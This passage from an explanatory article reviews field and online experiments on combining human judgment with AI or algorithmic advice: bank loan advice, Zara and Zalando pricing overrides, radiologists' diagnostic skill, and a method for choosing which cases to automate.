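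Even so, the bankers did not beat the AI. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70 per cent of the time and were on average 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The data are compatible with joint advice anywhere from about 8 points worse than the AI's to 2 points better. The results therefore do not show complementarity, which would require the joint advice to beat the AI's. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the joint advice was better than advice from bankers alone.

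### Customers who trust a banker more than an AI

The banker made more difference to whether customers followed the advice. Yang and colleagues recruited 137 customers at two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. Customers decided once without advice and once with it, and at least a tenth of them received the real outcome of one of their decisions. The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI and a second group that it came from a banker working with an AI. They gave a third group the same joint advice but told them only about the banker.

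Customers followed the joint advice 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI's, after adjustment for differences in the customers, loans and advice. On the four loans where the two kinds of advice were identical, they followed it 79 per cent of the time when a banker was involved and 68 per cent when it came from the AI alone. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones. Only the effect for riskier loans was statistically significant, but a rough calculation suggests the gap between the two effects could be due to chance.

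Customers do not seem to have expected a banker and an AI to be more accurate together. Those who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew about both. In an online follow-up, Yang and colleagues gave 87 people the same advice and told them all it was right about 70 per cent of the time. People still followed it 7 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. Those who were unsure of their own decisions reported more emotional trust in the banker, which statistically explained part of the effect.

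The banker made no detectable difference if F is the accuracy of the advice, but if F is what customers earn, the joint service did better than the AI alone because the advice was good and more people took it. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were 45 per cent higher, with the gain concentrated in riskier loans. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives heavy weight to avoiding a near-total loss, so average earnings in euros may have risen by less. They also warn that the same trust would lead customers to follow bad advice.

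Measuring customers' welfare by their earnings assumes that customers want the highest average return. A cautious customer could sensibly refuse a loan that a risk-neutral AI recommends. The bank gave everyone advice meant for a typical customer, so the experiment does not test advice tailored to each person's attitude to risk. It also does not show that the banker made people bolder, because following the advice could mean either investing or staying out.

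### Managers who wanted to clear the shelves

At the clothing company Zara, a manager for each country sets the discounts during clearance sales. In 2008 the company tested a tool that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8 per cent. Managers could overrule the tool, and once Zara introduced it more widely, they often did. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used records from seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

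In the winter campaign of 2010, managers followed 61 per cent of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46 per cent in countries with franchises. When they overruled it, they usually chose a lower price. The median recommendation was no further discount that week, while the median decision was a discount of about 20 per cent.

Zara paid its managers in proportion to revenue, which the tool maximised. Yet they seemed to follow an older rule, under which they cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale, and merged groups of products at one price so they had fewer prices to set. Clearing the stock can lower revenue. If a shop can sell 70 of its last 100 shirts at €20 or all 100 at €12, it earns €1,400 at the higher price and only €1,200 at the lower.

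The timing of the overrides fits the old rule. Managers of Zara's own stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override the tool for each extra week the stock was likely to last, and 2.6 points more likely for each extra price they had to set. Franchise managers also overrode it more when stock was moving slowly, but they were slightly less likely to do so when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad to hand over a harder problem.

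Zara then changed what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it began showing them their clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the tool then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the revenue figure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

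The change was largest, at 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least. Those who had followed it most began to follow it slightly less. Part of this contrast would probably have appeared anyway, since people with an unusually low or high score in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Zara also changed every manager's screen at once, so the estimate of 9.5 points holds only if the two kinds of store would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Revenue improved over the same period, but the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new screen.

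Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to habit and the prominence of stock figures, not to a conflict between the tool and the managers' incentives. The response to the new screen suggests that many franchise managers had no firm objective of their own and were pursuing Zara's with a poor method. A manager who had a good reason to clear stock, but one that the revenue figure left out, would have made similar choices, and omitted payoff bias would make those choices look like mistakes. But such a manager would have had little reason to change course after seeing last year's revenue.

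### When overruling the tool pays

Employees can also have information that a pricing or planning tool lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts, where letting merchants overrule a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

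The merchants may have had useful information about newer products, where the tool had less history to learn from. A merchant who was always optimistic about sales could also produce this pattern, by being right while demand was growing and wrong once growth stopped. Either way, the retailer could allow overrides only for products with growing demand, a simple form of routing.

The online fashion company Zalando tested a more detailed way to choose between overrides. Its algorithm sets a price for each product in each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can override it with a lower price. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomly blocked some of these overrides without telling the managers.

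They first blocked the half of the overrides that the company's forecasts rated worst, across about 33,000 products. This raised prices by 30 per cent and cut revenue by 60 per cent, but raised profit by 237 per cent. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because the overridden products earned little to begin with. They then ran an experiment on about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 per cent, and profit did not change significantly.

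That average combined good and bad overrides, which had different effects. Blocking the half with the better forecasts reduced profit, so those overrides had been helping. Blocking the other half seemed to increase profit, as in the earlier experiment, but this time the effect was not statistically significant. So a policy that kept the better half and blocked the rest would probably earn more than the algorithm alone or the algorithm with unrestricted overrides. Huelden and colleagues recommend such a policy but did not test it as a whole. They also had no comparison with managers who set every price themselves.

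The managers' overrides reflected both knowledge and a lack of skill. Managers knew about new trends that the algorithm could not yet detect, and often cut prices to clear products that were selling more slowly than expected. But they gave each product the same discount in every country, even where demand differed. Their objective may also have mattered, since blocking their overrides greatly reduced revenue, which would be a serious problem for a company that valued sales as well as profit.

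Zalando limits how far its algorithm can change a price, in case a forecast is wrong, but managers can exceed those limits. Huelden and colleagues suggest that this is another reason good overrides helped, and argue that exceeding the limits is safer when a manager and a forecast agree. An algorithm with looser limits might achieve some of the same gain alone, so it would be a useful single-agent benchmark.

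An experiment at an aluminium retailer nearly removed the difference in objectives between salesperson and machine. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) trained a model of each salesperson's past pricing and showed its price to that salesperson during new sales. Because each model copied the salesperson's pricing, it added no separate objective. Profit rose, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute the gain to reducing biases that varied over time, which is an improvement in skill.

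### Telling caution from a lack of skill

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, shows that a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia more often than a colleague may be worse at reading X-rays. A hospital might mistake this for a stronger dislike of missed cases. The difference matters for a joint policy because an AI could make up for a lack of skill without changing anyone's objective.

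The method requires hospitals to assign patients to radiologists at random, so each sees a similar mix. It then compares the number of diagnoses each radiologist makes to the number of cases they miss. The following table is an illustration, not data from the study. Each radiologist sees 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. Readings follow a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients. For ill patients, they centre on 3 if the radiologist is skilled and on 1.5 if not. Each radiologist sets the best threshold for their own skill and objective.

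| Radiologist | Diagnosed | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, counts a miss as 4 false alarms | 240 | 13 | 53 |
| Skilled, counts a miss as 16 false alarms | 315 | 5 | 120 |
| Less skilled, counts a miss as 4 false alarms | 336 | 45 | 181 |

A skilled radiologist who becomes more cautious diagnoses more patients and misses fewer cases, whereas a less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases. A lower threshold for diagnosis cannot by itself explain the extra misses, because it can only catch more of the ill patients. A radiologist who diagnoses more people but catches fewer of the ill must also be raising more false alarms, and so is less accurate with both ill and healthy patients.

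In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients tended to miss more cases. *The role of diagnostic skill*, in Microeconomic Insights, explains that the diagnosis and miss rates are enough to rank radiologists by skill if hospitals assign patients at random. To estimate how much the radiologists disliked each kind of error, Chan and colleagues needed a model with further assumptions. The model suggests that radiologists considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, and that this led the less skilled to diagnose more people because they were less certain after looking at an X-ray that a patient was well.

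In a study of more than 4 million potential cases of pneumonia, skill explained 39 per cent of the variation in radiologists' diagnostic decisions and, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), nearly 80 per cent of the variation in missed cases. Radiologists can still have different objectives, but a hospital that inferred them from diagnosis rates alone could be badly wrong. It might mistake the less skilled radiologist in the table for a cautious one, even though that radiologist has the same objective as the skilled colleague who diagnoses 240 patients.

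This mistake could lead to a harmful policy. If the hospital ordered the less skilled radiologist to diagnose only 240 patients too, missed cases would rise from 45 to 69 and false alarms would fall from 181 to 109. If each miss counts as 4 false alarms, total harm would rise from 363 to 384. Chan and colleagues similarly found that policies to improve skill worked better than uniform guidelines.

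### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving the radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them contextual information did.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors in how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they showed correlation neglect, treating the predictions as independent of what they already knew. Either error can occur even when the radiologist and the AI have the same objectives. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend assigning most cases either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone.

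A hospital could also change the AI. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. The AI's predictions and people's own judgments would then be closer to independent, so treating them as independent would do less harm. Such an AI might be less accurate alone but lead to better joint decisions, like the jointly trained models that Wilder and colleagues tested.

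### Deciding which cases to automate

To decide which cases to give to whom, an organisation does not need to know why people use advice badly. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose measuring only the result. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and assume that these estimates are accurate on average. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x will answer correctly. An AI that simply follows its own estimate is right with probability

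max{x, 1 − x}.

The organisation should automate a case if the AI is more likely to be right than a person, and otherwise leave it to a person. Suppose people are right 88 per cent of the time when the AI's estimate is 95 per cent, and 70 per cent of the time when it is 55 per cent. The organisation should automate the cases at 95 per cent, because the AI would be right in 95 per cent of them, and give the cases at 55 per cent to a person.

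V is what economists call a sufficient statistic, meaning it summarises everything about people's behaviour needed to choose the policy. This holds only if people's accuracy depends on x and not on how the AI expresses x or which other cases the AI handles. Under that assumption, measurements from one arrangement can predict the results of many others.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested the method in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true or false, with estimates from GPT-4o. They measured V, used it to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, and then tried all five on participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the observed accuracy.

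The best arrangement automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. It was significantly more accurate than full automation and better than leaving every case to people, so it meets the test for complementarity. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the cases, because the results were statistically indistinguishable whether or not people saw the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases. When people made every decision, seeing the estimate clearly helped, and a three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability.

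People again gave the AI's estimates too little weight, but for a different reason than in the radiology experiment. They interpreted the estimates roughly correctly but trusted their own information too much. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this barely affected the quality of their information.

Everyone in the experiment was trying to classify statements correctly, so the gains came from information and skill. The method could still be useful when objectives differ. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that V can measure whatever the organisation cares about, even if people do not share its goal. A hospital could measure the average harm when a doctor decides and automate cases where the model alone would cause less harm, without needing to know whether the doctor is cautious or mistaken.

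The method can also estimate what happens when the AI improves. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and kept V the same. The best arrangement still assigned some cases to people, though far fewer, and was negligibly more accurate than full automation. This calculation assumes that people would do as well on the cases where the newer model is uncertain as they did on those where GPT-4o was. If the remaining cases are also harder for people, the calculation may overstate even that small advantage.
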